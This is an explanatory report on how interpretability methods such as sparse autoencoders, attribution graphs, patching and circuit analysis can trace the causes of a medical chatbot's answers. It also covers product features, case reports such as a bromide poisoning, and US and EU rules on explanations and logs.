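Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations from a large collection of features, of which only a few may be active at once. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, write this as

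x ≈ x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

where x is the list of activations at one token, x₀ is a constant, each d is a fixed direction belonging to one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active, usually zero. Training rewards the network for rebuilding x accurately and penalises it for using many features. To find out what a feature stands for, people or another language model read the passages in which it is most active. If these all mention blood thinners, "blood thinners" becomes its label.

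Most sparse autoencoders learn from text of every kind, so they use much of their capacity on common patterns. O'Neill and colleagues trained theirs on about 195,000 medical questions with answers, using activations from layer 20 of two small Gemma models. These autoencoders explained about 15 to 20% more of the variation in the activations than general ones did, and their features included "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations".

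The match between a feature and its label is only a correlation. A feature that is active whenever a patient has mononucleosis may have no influence on what the model recommends. O'Neill and colleagues also put the rebuilt activations back into the model and found that it predicted text better with them than with a general autoencoder's version. This intervention tests all the features together, so it does not show the effect of any single one.

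A collection of features can also have gaps. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. They also cite research that found that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. If a search finds no feature for kidney disease, the model may still be using the patient's kidney result.

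### Building an attribution graph

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how features influence each other in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. They trained a network with 30 million features to replace the model's MLPs. Then, for one prompt at a time, they calculated how strongly each active feature increased or decreased the activity of later features and the probability of the next token. The result is an attribution graph, in which the points are features and the arrows are influences. The graphs that Walker and Ewetz build with CAGE connect pieces of text instead.

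A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove points and arrows that contribute little and group by hand the features with similar meanings. They also include error nodes, which stand for whatever the features fail to reproduce. These nodes affect the output but have no interpretation.

The graph describes the replacement network, and the real model might work differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore test the graph's predictions by changing features in the real model. In their introductory example, Claude is given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas and completes it with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppress the Texas features and activate the California features, the model answers "Sacramento". The graph also has arrows straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step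 route.

Some of these tests are less demanding than they look. The software holds activations in the earlier layers at the altered values, so direct effects on features in those layers must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues consider a change in the model's output the most important evidence.

### A diagnosis that the prompt never names

In their main medical example, Lindsey and colleagues described a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. They had Claude name the one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine), both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy.

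The prompt never mentions preeclampsia. Even so, several features that are usually active when a text names or discusses the disease were active before Claude wrote its answer. The graph linked the input to the answer as follows:

- Features for pregnancy and for each of the woman's symptoms and test results activated the preeclampsia features. Pregnancy had the strongest influence, followed by blood pressure, and the others contributed less.
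- The same findings also activated features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which can cause pain in the same place.
- The preeclampsia features activated features for other signs of the disease, including visual problems and protein in the urine, and these made the two answers more likely.

To test the middle step, the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in the real model. The features for other signs of preeclampsia became inactive, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease, which was the rival diagnosis in the graph.

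The suppression test supports the route through preeclampsia more directly than deleting facts from the prompt could, because it changes that step and leaves the prompt unchanged. A model might also ask about vision because a headache with nausea suggests migraine. Its answer would still depend on the patient's symptoms and use the same words, so deleting those symptoms might not distinguish the two routes.

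Suppressing the preeclampsia features gives strong evidence that they influence the answer, but it does not show how much each symptom mattered. The size of the change is also harder to interpret, because suppression can be more drastic than switching a feature off. In the Dallas example, it meant setting features to a negative multiple of their normal value, a state the model might never reach by itself.

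After its answer, Claude wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia and that visual disturbances were a warning sign. Here the stated reason agrees with the graph.

### A graph that left the question open

The case of a 45-year-old man was less clear. He had been tired and increasingly short of breath for a month, and his ankles swelled by the end of the day. Claude sensibly suggested asking about chest pain, but his symptoms point to heart failure, and chest pain is more typical of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart.

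The graph contained features for both conditions, and both made the word "chest" more likely. The heart failure features received input from the swollen ankles and the shortness of breath, as expected. The acute coronary syndrome features received only weak input from any symptom, so it was unclear what had activated them. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis, or whether the danger of a heart attack had affected its choice.

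In its written explanation, Claude confidently answered both questions. It said that the presence or absence of chest pain would change the diagnostic approach and the urgency. That may be why it chose the question, but the graph doesn't confirm or refute this. Claude might have asked simply because it associates heart complaints with chest pain.

*Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, by Tan, Xue and colleagues, also reports such direct associations in Gemma-2-2b, a smaller open model with about 2 billion parameters. Its attribution graphs show that when the model correctly diagnosed diabetes, it relied mainly on direct links from the symptoms to the disease. Other paths went through intermediate medical concepts, and some of these contained medical errors. After further training on medical cases, features on correct paths were more active and those on wrong paths were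 less active. However, the researchers had sorted correct paths from wrong ones by hand, using only 10 cases, and the training raised diagnostic accuracy only from 50.8% to 52.3%.

A doctor might accept a diagnosis reached by direct association, since experienced doctors also recognise common diseases without reasoning through each step. Direct association becomes a problem when the patient's case is unusual. The graph can help by showing which kind of path contributed to the answer, provided someone tests that path in the real model.

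### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The examples they publish are successes, which they acknowledge are a biased sample, and even these show only a small part of what the model does. They describe the preeclampsia case as simple, with textbook symptoms, and warn that it does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert. They found that Claude generally used many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

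Another gap is that the graph takes the model's attention patterns as given. It can show that information about blood pressure reached the final token and what it did there, but not why the model attended to blood pressure. For a chatbot connected to years of records, this could be the most important question, because if the chatbot overlooked a poor kidney result, the failure may lie in the attention step.

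Reading a graph also takes skill and time. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture after one or two hours, and the tests take more time. This much work is reasonable for investigating a serious error but not for explaining every reply to a patient.

Examining the model's internals can reveal causes that nobody would think to look for in the text. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. They had already found features that make Claude decline to answer. These are active by default, but features for familiar people and topics suppress them. Karpathy's name activated the familiarity features, although Claude did not have the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude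 declined to answer. If a health chatbot invented a study by a well-known cardiologist, the cause might likewise be the familiarity of the name.

### Information that a model holds but may not use

Several studies have looked for medical concepts in the activations of many models. Their results are easy to overstate, because finding a concept there doesn't show that it affects the answer.

Marinescu and colleagues mapped where five open models process information about age, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses. They combined four methods. The two causal ones were activation patching and layer removal. To remove a layer, they let its input pass through unchanged, and GPT-4o then rated how much worse the answer became. The other two methods leave the model unchanged. In one, they plotted the activations in two dimensions and checked whether similar cases lay close together. In the other, they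 measured how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in each layer's weights.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the combined map puts most medical knowledge in the first half of the model. Age appears in layers 0 to 5 and drugs in layers 15 to 45, while the evidence on doses was inconclusive. A researcher could use this map to decide where to start patching. But removing a layer may ruin a medical answer because the model needs that layer to write at all, and the worst score on GPT-4o's scale was for gibberish. The map therefore can't show that a layer is specifically medical.

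The most striking findings come from two-dimensional plots of the models' internal representations. In Llama's layer 37, the representation of age jumps between 17 and 18. Some late stages of Parkinson's disease lie closer to good health than earlier stages do. In most of the models, drugs group more by medical specialty than by how they work. These patterns are correlational, and reducing thousands of numbers to two dimensions can distort distances. The jump in age might lead a chatbot to give 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds different advice, but to establish this, someone would have to change the age, patch that layer and check the advice.

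In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (October 2026), Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues tested both whether a model holds a concept and whether it uses that concept. They took 8,617 hospital discharge summaries whose main diagnosis a trained coder had assigned to one of 17 chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. For each chapter, they averaged the sparse features active in its summaries and subtracted the average for all other summaries. Converting this difference back into activations gave a direction that represents the chapter.

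The first results are correlational. In all 11 open models, a single feature could separate a chapter's notes from the rest fairly well. At the best layer, it ranked a random note from the chapter above a random other note 80 to 92% of the time in the Qwen models and 70 to 90% in the Gemma models (chance is 50%). The features responded much more to whole clinical descriptions than to the bare name of a disease. They worked less well on patients' own questions, where the features in the Qwen models kept 45 to 86% of their advantage over chance. A feature that scored 90% on hospital notes might therefore score 68 to 84% on patients' messages.

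For the causal test, Vaidyanathan and colleagues asked each model to choose the right chapter from 17 lettered options and added that chapter's direction to the activations at the last token. They chose the layer and strength on half of the notes and measured the effect on the other half. To rule out the possibility that any change to the activations would have the same effect, they also added random directions of the same size. The table shows the probability of the correct letter for five of the models.

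| Model | Before | Change with the right direction | Difference from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.376 | +0.069 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.581 | +0.041 | +0.057 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.496 | +0.019 | +0.025 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.483 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 0.553 | +0.001 | 0.000 |

The last column can exceed the change itself because random directions sometimes made the model worse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that all 11 models use these concepts causally. The evidence is good for the Qwen models, where the opposite push also lowered the probability and the direction of a wrong chapter served as a further control. It is weak for some Gemma models. Two of the 11 estimates have confidence intervals that include zero, and in two models the right direction did no better than random ones. One of these two models, MedGemma-4B, used features learned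 from its parent model, which may have affected the result.

Changing a concept had the most effect in different layers from those where it was easiest to detect. Detection worked almost equally well at every depth, but in Qwen3-8B-Base, pushing along the concept's direction moved the probability by 0.283 in the most effective layers and by 0.022 at other depths where the concept was just as easy to detect. "Takes a blood thinner" could therefore be detectable in an early layer but have little direct effect on the answer there.

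### When an estimate replaces the patch

Patching each component separately takes a new run every time, and Llama 3.3 70B has more than 5,000 attention heads alone. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from a single gradient calculation. If M is the output of interest, a a component's activation and δ the change that the patch would make, then

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

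estimated effect = (gradient of M at a) × δ

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose the output were M = 2a − a² and the patch moved a from 0 to 1. The gradient at 0 is 2, so the estimate is 2, but the true effect is 1. Adding half the second derivative times the square of the change in a, which is ½ × (−2) × 1² = −1, corrects the estimate to 1.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) apply this correction to language models. They show that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, so correcting for the shape of the patched component alone doesn't help. Their results table covers 14 combinations of model and task. The errors below are averaged over the five components with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects.

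| Model and task | Attribution patching | With correction | With correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling a fact | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well for most of the name tasks, in which a model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. For Pythia, a single correction step made the estimate much worse because the patch was too large. On factual tasks, the error stays large even after five steps, at 32% to 64% of the range across the five models tested. This is discouraging for medical use, because knowing that warfarin and ibuprofen shouldn't be taken together is closer to recalling a fact than to choosing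 between two names.

Errors of this size can hide an important component. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. With the correction it rose to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also provide a warning score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In the example above, it is 1/2 = 0.5. On Pythia, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much. The score is therefore useful for choosing which components to patch properly. Zhang and Wang tested models with up to 9 billion parameters, mostly by changing a single token, whereas two patients' messages would usually differ in many tokens.

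### How much a small circuit accounts for

A list of every connection that contributed to an answer would be complete but unreadable. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for small sets of connections that nearly reproduce a model's answer to one question. They searched the model itself, partly because replacement networks like Anthropic's often fail to reproduce the model's activations.

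Their measure compares three versions of the model's performance. L(model) is the result on the original question, L(changed) the result when a key clue is missing from the question, and L(circuit) the result when only the chosen connections carry the original information:

faithfulness = 1 − |L(model) − L(circuit)| / |L(model) − L(changed)|

with a minimum of zero. On multiple-choice questions, L is the probability of the right option minus the average for the wrong ones. If the model scores 0.80, the version without the clue 0.30 and the circuit 0.60, then faithfulness is 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.60.

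Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, has 386,713 connections. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, circuits with 5,000 of these connections, or 1.3%, reached an average faithfulness of about 0.60. Wu and Barez found these circuits by rewording each question nine times, building a circuit from each of the ten versions and keeping the circuit that best reproduced the answer to the original question. With the original wording alone, the usual method needed about 200,000 connections, more than half the total, to do as well.

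The result shows that a small part of a model can carry much of what the model needs for one answer. The other 98.7% may still matter, since the circuit misses 40% of the difference. The circuit is also not unique. In a test on GPT-2, Wu and Barez compared circuits of 500 connections for the same sentence and its variants, and only 66 connections appeared in all of them. They see these 66 as a sign of a common mechanism. The small overlap also means that most of any one circuit is replaceable, so a doctor shown a single circuit should not take it as the only route to the answer.

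The faithfulness score seems to identify more useful circuits. On 32 sentences where GPT-2 strongly favoured a stereotypical "he" or "she", switching off gender features in the most faithful circuit reduced the difference between the two probabilities by 0.063 on average, compared with 0.011 for the least faithful circuit. The original difference was 0.54, so most of the bias remained even with the most faithful circuit.

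### From one token to a whole reply

Nearly all these results concern a single token, such as an option letter or the first word of "visual disturbances". The preeclampsia question was worded so that this word came next, so one graph could cover the important choice. A chatbot's reply may contain hundreds of tokens, and its advice may depend on several of them.

Internal tests could at least show whether a reason was active before the model wrote it. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Claude writes two rhyming lines, the second ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed them, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. Similarly, a representation of bleeding risk could be active before a chatbot writes "Avoid", even though it mentions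 bleeding only later. Suppressing that representation at that point would test whether it led to the warning.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues followed their 17 medical concepts through 170 answers or continued notes per model, each up to 2,000 tokens long. The correct chapter stayed more active than the average chapter throughout. This doesn't show that the concept affects what the model writes next. A model writing about heart disease takes its own earlier words about the heart as input, so the concept could remain active just because the text keeps mentioning it.

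They also kept adding the correct chapter's direction while three models wrote a diagnosis in free text for 1,624 patients each. This produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred patients, where a diagnosis counted as correct if it belonged to the right one of 17 broad chapters. Adding random directions didn't help, and adding a wrong chapter's direction made the results worse. The concepts therefore affect longer answers, but only slightly. The method couldn't separate the effect of warfarin from that of a heart valve, since both would point to the circulatory system.

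In a final comparison, a surgeon in training and a medical student judged pairs of answers to questions about bones, joints and muscles. They preferred the answer with the more active musculoskeletal concept in 56% of all pairs, which is close to chance, but in 76% of the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activity. This is another correlation, since staying on the subject may both make an answer appeal to the judges and keep the concept active.

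### Who can look inside

All these methods require access to the model's activations, and most also require changing them. Lindsey and colleagues could study Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic owns it. People who use a closed model through a chat window or a paid programming interface can't repeat the preeclampsia test, and neither can a hospital that builds its chatbot on such a model. They have to rely on what the company chooses to investigate and publish.

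Outsiders can study an open model instead, but it may be a poor stand-in. The same kind of push changed the answers of Qwen models and barely affected some Gemma models. Marinescu and colleagues found that removing a layer severely damaged the answers of Gemma and MedGemma but did less damage to those of the other three models. A link that researchers find in one model may therefore not exist in another.

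A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can save the exact input behind a worrying reply and patch the same model that produced it. It would still have to check separately for any text that a safety filter added.

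## What existing systems record, show and must show

Some researchers design chatbots so that at least one step between the message and the answer follows rules anyone can read. Commercial products instead display some of the sources and personal records behind a reply. The law in the United States and Europe sometimes requires an explanation, but a company could usually give it without knowing what caused a particular answer.

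### A diagnosis by arithmetic

Tabassum and Kaiser (2025), in *Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot that ranks 14 conditions, from malaria to migraine. GPT-4o first turns the patient's words into standard symptoms, so that "feeling hot all over" becomes fever. The software compares these with a list of 6 to 10 symptoms for each condition and asks about others that would help separate the leading candidates. Each symptom has a weight, and the score of a condition is

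score = Σ (α × weight of each confirmed symptom) − Σ (0.8 × weight of each denied symptom)

where α is 1 for an exact match and 0.6 for a symptom that is only close in meaning. Suppose a patient confirms a cough (weight 1), reports something close to fatigue (weight 0.5) and denies chest pain (weight 1). With these invented weights, tuberculosis scores 1 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.5. Without the denial it would score 1.3, so the denial lowered the score by exactly 0.8, and nobody has to run the chatbot a hundred times to find that out.

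The formula in the paper has an extra minus sign, so denying a symptom would raise the score. The screenshots show the intended behaviour, with tuberculosis dropping to 19% and viral fever rising to 27% when a patient denies chest pain. A reader can catch this error because the paper states the rule.

Other parts of the system are harder to interpret. In one of its two best configurations, 70% of the matching score came from the overall similarity between the patient's symptoms and each condition's profile, which a neural network computes. GPT-4o decides which symptoms enter the calculation. If it misses one, the arithmetic still explains the ranking correctly, but the ranking is based on an incomplete list. GPT-4o also writes the final assessment. In a sample report on tuberculosis, the assessment lists "relevant risk factors" such as contact with tuberculosis patients or a weakened immune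 system, but the reader can't tell whether the patient reported any of them. Tabassum and Kaiser acknowledge that the faithfulness of the written reasoning is unverified.

The chatbot ranked the right condition first in 90% of 84 test cases and among the top three in all of them. However, ChatGPT had generated the cases, and three simple text classifiers reached 89%. Two of those classifiers, naive Bayes and logistic regression, give a probability for every condition, so they can also produce a top three, although Tabassum and Kaiser argue that they can't. The study didn't test GPT-4o alone, so the readable step's effect on accuracy is unknown. The step does take time, since the chatbot asked almost 20 questions per case, and 20 is its maximum. It stops earlier only if it has confirmed eight symptoms, and the simulated patients had only six or seven.

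### Fifty questions between a note and a prediction

*ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) turns a hospital admission note into readable questions and answers before predicting whether the patient will die in intensive care. A large language model reads 1,000 notes and proposes 20 questions for each, such as "What is the patient's age?" The software merges duplicates and keeps the 50 questions that the model rated highest in total importance. The same model then answers all 50 for every patient, writing "N/A" if the note doesn't contain the answer. A smaller language model makes the prediction from these answers alone.

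This design limits what can influence the prediction. A hospital can remove a question about occupation, and a tester can change the age from 58 to 28 without changing anything else, which is much harder in ordinary prose. But the answers are free text, so they can still reveal other information. For example, an answer about previous surgery might mention a hysterectomy and so reveal the patient's sex.

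Both models remain opaque. The first can misread the note or invent an answer, and the second does not show how it weighs the 50 answers. K and colleagues say that their pipeline identifies which features the prediction used but not how they influenced it. Strictly, it identifies only which features were available to the smaller model, which may ignore many of them.

To measure how much worse the models predict from the answers than from the full notes, K and colleagues trained the same small models directly on the notes and compared the results by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived. The best Llama-based model scored 0.889 on the notes and 0.860 on the answers, and the best Qwen-based one scored 0.882 and 0.869. With only the top ten questions, a Llama model reached 0.849, but a Qwen model fell to 0.741.

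K and colleagues suggest replacing the final model with a separate small network for each question and adding up the outputs:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(answer 1) + f₂(answer 2) + … + f₅₀(answer 50)

Anyone could then read off how much each answer contributed. But a plain sum is poorly suited to cases like warfarin and ibuprofen, where much of the danger comes from taking the two together. Representing that requires an extra term for the pair, and 50 questions form 1,225 pairs.

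A health chatbot could use a similar design, with one model extracting clinical facts from the message and another writing advice from those facts only. The sister's enthusiasm for ibuprofen could then affect the advice only by changing which facts the first model extracted. But the chatbot would also lose any important fact that nobody had thought to ask the first model for.

### Citing documents while writing

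*Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) presents LoDIT, a method that marks each retrieved document with a label such as "AA" or "BB". These labels are tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the model computes a logit for each one whenever it chooses the next token. The method reads these logits, so the model can write ordinary prose without printing the labels. LoDIT cites a document for a sentence if the document's label has a logit above 3 for more than 75% of the sentence's tokens.

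In an untrained model, these logits contain little information about the documents. Albarede and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,312 examples with annotated citations. The target logit was 4 for documents that the annotation cited for the sentence, 2 for other documents in the input and −2 for documents not in the input.

The paper describes the resulting scores as capturing each document's causal influence. The training gives little reason to believe this, because the model learned to predict which document an annotator would cite. Albarede and colleagues include causal reliance in their definition of a faithful citation, but their citation measure checks only that the document was in the input and supports the statement. They did not remove cited documents to see whether the sentences changed.

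The method did not make answers less accurate. The table compares LoDIT with the same model trained to cite sources in a more conventional way, on three sets of general-knowledge questions. Higher scores are better.

| Question set | Correct answers, conventional | Correct answers, LoDIT | Citation quality, conventional | Citation quality, LoDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 53.6 | 61.5 | 84.5 | 82.7 |
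| QAMPARI | 10.7 | 31.7 | 51.1 | 41.9 |
| ELI5 | 25.5 | 28.0 | 39.9 | 53.3 |

LoDIT gave better answers on all three sets but better citations on only one. It was trained on two additional datasets, which may partly explain why its answers were better.

### What ChatGPT shows

People who use a commercial chatbot depend on what its maker chooses to display. At the launch in July, ChatGPT asked before using connected health records. By late November, the default setting was "Allow low-risk actions", according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*. The stricter settings include "Allow read actions", so the default probably now lets ChatGPT read a medication list without asking each time.

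Some health answers don't follow a question. A user can select a lab result and get an explanation without typing anything, and ChatGPT can send an update when new records arrive. These answers have no user message to edit, so testing them means changing the records or the health profile that ChatGPT keeps.

When ChatGPT uses personal information, a list called Sources may appear under the reply. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the list can include past chats, saved memories, files and connected emails. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response. The list is also not shown when a user shares the conversation through a link. If the woman with the sore knee sent her doctor such a link, the doctor would see the advice about ibuprofen but not that an old chat about her ulcer had contributed to it.

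Memory can also affect an answer through web search, because ChatGPT may use remembered details to improve its search query. A remembered ulcer could then change which pages the model reads, as the word "warfarin" did in the knee example. Listing the memory as a source would not show whether it affected the answer directly or through the search.

One ChatGPT feature allows a rough experiment. Before starting a temporary chat, the user can select "Unpersonalized", which excludes memories, custom instructions and plugins, including the connected health data. The woman could ask her question several times in such chats and several times in normal ones. If the warning appeared only in the normal chats, something in her personal data probably mattered, though she wouldn't know what. The test is also incomplete in rare, high-risk situations, where OpenAI may still use limited safety-related context.

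Users cannot see the hidden instructions or token probabilities. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, which leaves the reader another step removed from whatever produced the answer. The model can also differ between users. At the July launch, OpenAI gave free users GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users GPT-5.6 Sol, so two patients could send the same words and get different advice because of their subscriptions.

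Products for clinicians remove some of these influences. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the type of memory that updates itself from past chats is off by default. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that OpenAI, in its terms for the product, tells clinicians to verify the output and not to rely primarily or solely on it.

Hospitals can also build their own generative AI tools. Liu and colleagues describe one that doctors at Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan have used on dialysis rounds since April 2024. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the tool already follows all their recommendations on tracing statements to sources, and it has not had a prospective clinical trial.

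### A poisoning without a log

One case shows how little doctors can reconstruct after a harmful conversation. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He developed hallucinations, tried to escape and spent three weeks in hospital. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3.

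The man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to eliminate chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online and used it for three months. He said he had read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. The doctors thought the reply was probably about other uses, such as cleaning.

The physicians who reported the case never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This proves that one of the two possible models could produce such a reply. It is weak evidence of how often the model would do so, because a single positive result is compatible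 with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%.

The missing words are needed to determine what went wrong. If the man asked for a substitute for salt in food and ChatGPT suggested bromide, the advice was dangerous. If he asked a general chemistry question, the reply may have been correct, and the fault was at most a missing warning or follow-up question. He may even have ignored a warning from ChatGPT. He was also running what he saw as a personal experiment, inspired by his study of nutrition at college, so he might have looked for a substitute elsewhere without the chatbot.

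The chat log would show which of these conversations took place, but not why ChatGPT mentioned bromide. To find out why, an investigator would have to change the man's question and compare the replies. Besides the log, this would require the exact model and any hidden instructions or earlier conversation in its input.

### The FDA and the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, the nearest thing to a duty to explain is part of the test for whether software counts as a medical device. Since 2016, the law has exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, and it must support recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.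 The Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding document whose current version dates from 29 January.

For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling include the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. According to an article in the National Law Review, the software should also present relevant patient information, including what is unknown. The FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it, according to another article in the same publication.

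None of these items requires a test of what caused the recommendation. Suppose a tool recommends that a patient on warfarin avoid ibuprofen. If it shows the pharmacist the medication list and the leaflet, she can judge the advice herself, which is the purpose of the criterion. The company doesn't have to prove that either document influenced the model. The company could also truthfully list kidney function as a required input even if the patient's result had no effect on the model's output.

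The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so this criterion gives the woman with the sore knee no right to review the basis of the advice, even though she is less able than a professional to judge it. Software for patients that meets the definition of a device falls under the FDA's other digital health policies, and the agency currently chooses not to enforce device requirements for some of it. Whether software is a device depends heavily on its intended use, and OpenAI says Health in ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

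### European rules

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required that people be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This duty covers health chatbots but doesn't include explaining their answers.

The Act's stricter duties cover high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Makers of these systems must provide instructions that help the organisations using them to interpret the output, and the systems must record events automatically. The Act also requires effective human oversight, as Liu and colleagues note. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for such devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

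Article 86 of the Act goes further and gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain listed high-risk systems, such as those for emergency patient triage, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a hospital used a chatbot to decide who sees a doctor first, it might have to explain that the chatbot rated a patient as non-urgent and that a nurse confirmed the rating. It could do so without knowing which of the patient's words led to the rating. The start date for the listed systems was originally August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027.

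The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to requiring a causal account. People subject to a significant, purely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A hospital might therefore still have to provide this information even if a staff member routinely approves whatever a triage chatbot recommends.

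In February 2025, the same court explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

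That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual edit. A credit agency can change the customer's income in its formula and read off the new score, but the same comparison with a chatbot takes many runs. If companies ever have to give such explanations for decisions based on a language model, they will have to keep enough information to run these tests.

The ruling probably doesn't cover the woman's conversation, because the chatbot only advised her and she decided what to take. It is more likely to cover a clinic that lets a chatbot refuse appointments. The law is less clear when a doctor makes the final decision. Mesinovic and colleagues report growing agreement that clinicians must sufficiently understand the medically relevant factors behind a model's output, even when it is only a recommendation. A list of sources doesn't necessarily give them that understanding.

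### What a log must hold

To replay an answer, a tester has to give the same model the same input. Testing what caused it requires further information, depending on the question:

| What the log holds | What it allows a tester to do |
|---|---|
| The complete input, including hidden instructions, memories and health records | Change one fact and keep the rest |
| The search query, the retrieved passages and a dated copy of the document library | Keep the passages fixed or run the search again |
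| The exact versions of the model and the safety filters | Test the system that gave the answer |
| The sampling settings and random draws | Ask how this particular reply would have changed |
| Every generated token with its probability, including hidden reasoning | Check the replay and rescore the original answer |
| The text before and after each safety filter | Separate the model's words from the filter's |
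| The final display and the user's edits | Establish what the patient or doctor read |

Liu and colleagues recommend recording the model and prompt versions, the sources, timestamps, outputs, user edits and an audit trail. These records would help a hospital find out who approved a bad answer and which documents were involved. Without the complete input, however, the hospital could not test whether the patient's age or an old memory had caused the error.

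A version name is useful only while the model exists. If a company retires a model and deletes its weights, no one can replay the input, even from a perfect record. Companies could keep old weights for investigations without offering those models to the public.

An exact replay can also fail because servers process many users' requests together, and tiny rounding differences between batches can occasionally change which token the software picks, even with the same random draws. The tester should therefore first feed the original answer back into the model and compare its token probabilities with those in the log. If they nearly match, the setup is probably right. Large differences suggest that something is missing, such as a hidden instruction.

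The log doesn't have to contain the model's activations. For Llama 3.3 70B, saving one list of 8,192 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 1.3 million bytes per token

Storing the activations for an input and reply totalling 10,500 tokens takes almost 14 gigabytes. Storing the tokens takes only about 42 kilobytes, at four bytes each, and anyone with the model's weights can recompute the activations from them.

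Privacy is a greater obstacle than storage, because a log that can reproduce a health answer contains the patient's health data. OpenAI deletes synced records within 30 days after a user disconnects the account, and it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Deleting this data protects users, but it can destroy evidence before anyone notices the harm. For example, the man in the bromide case had been taking bromide for three months when he reached the hospital.

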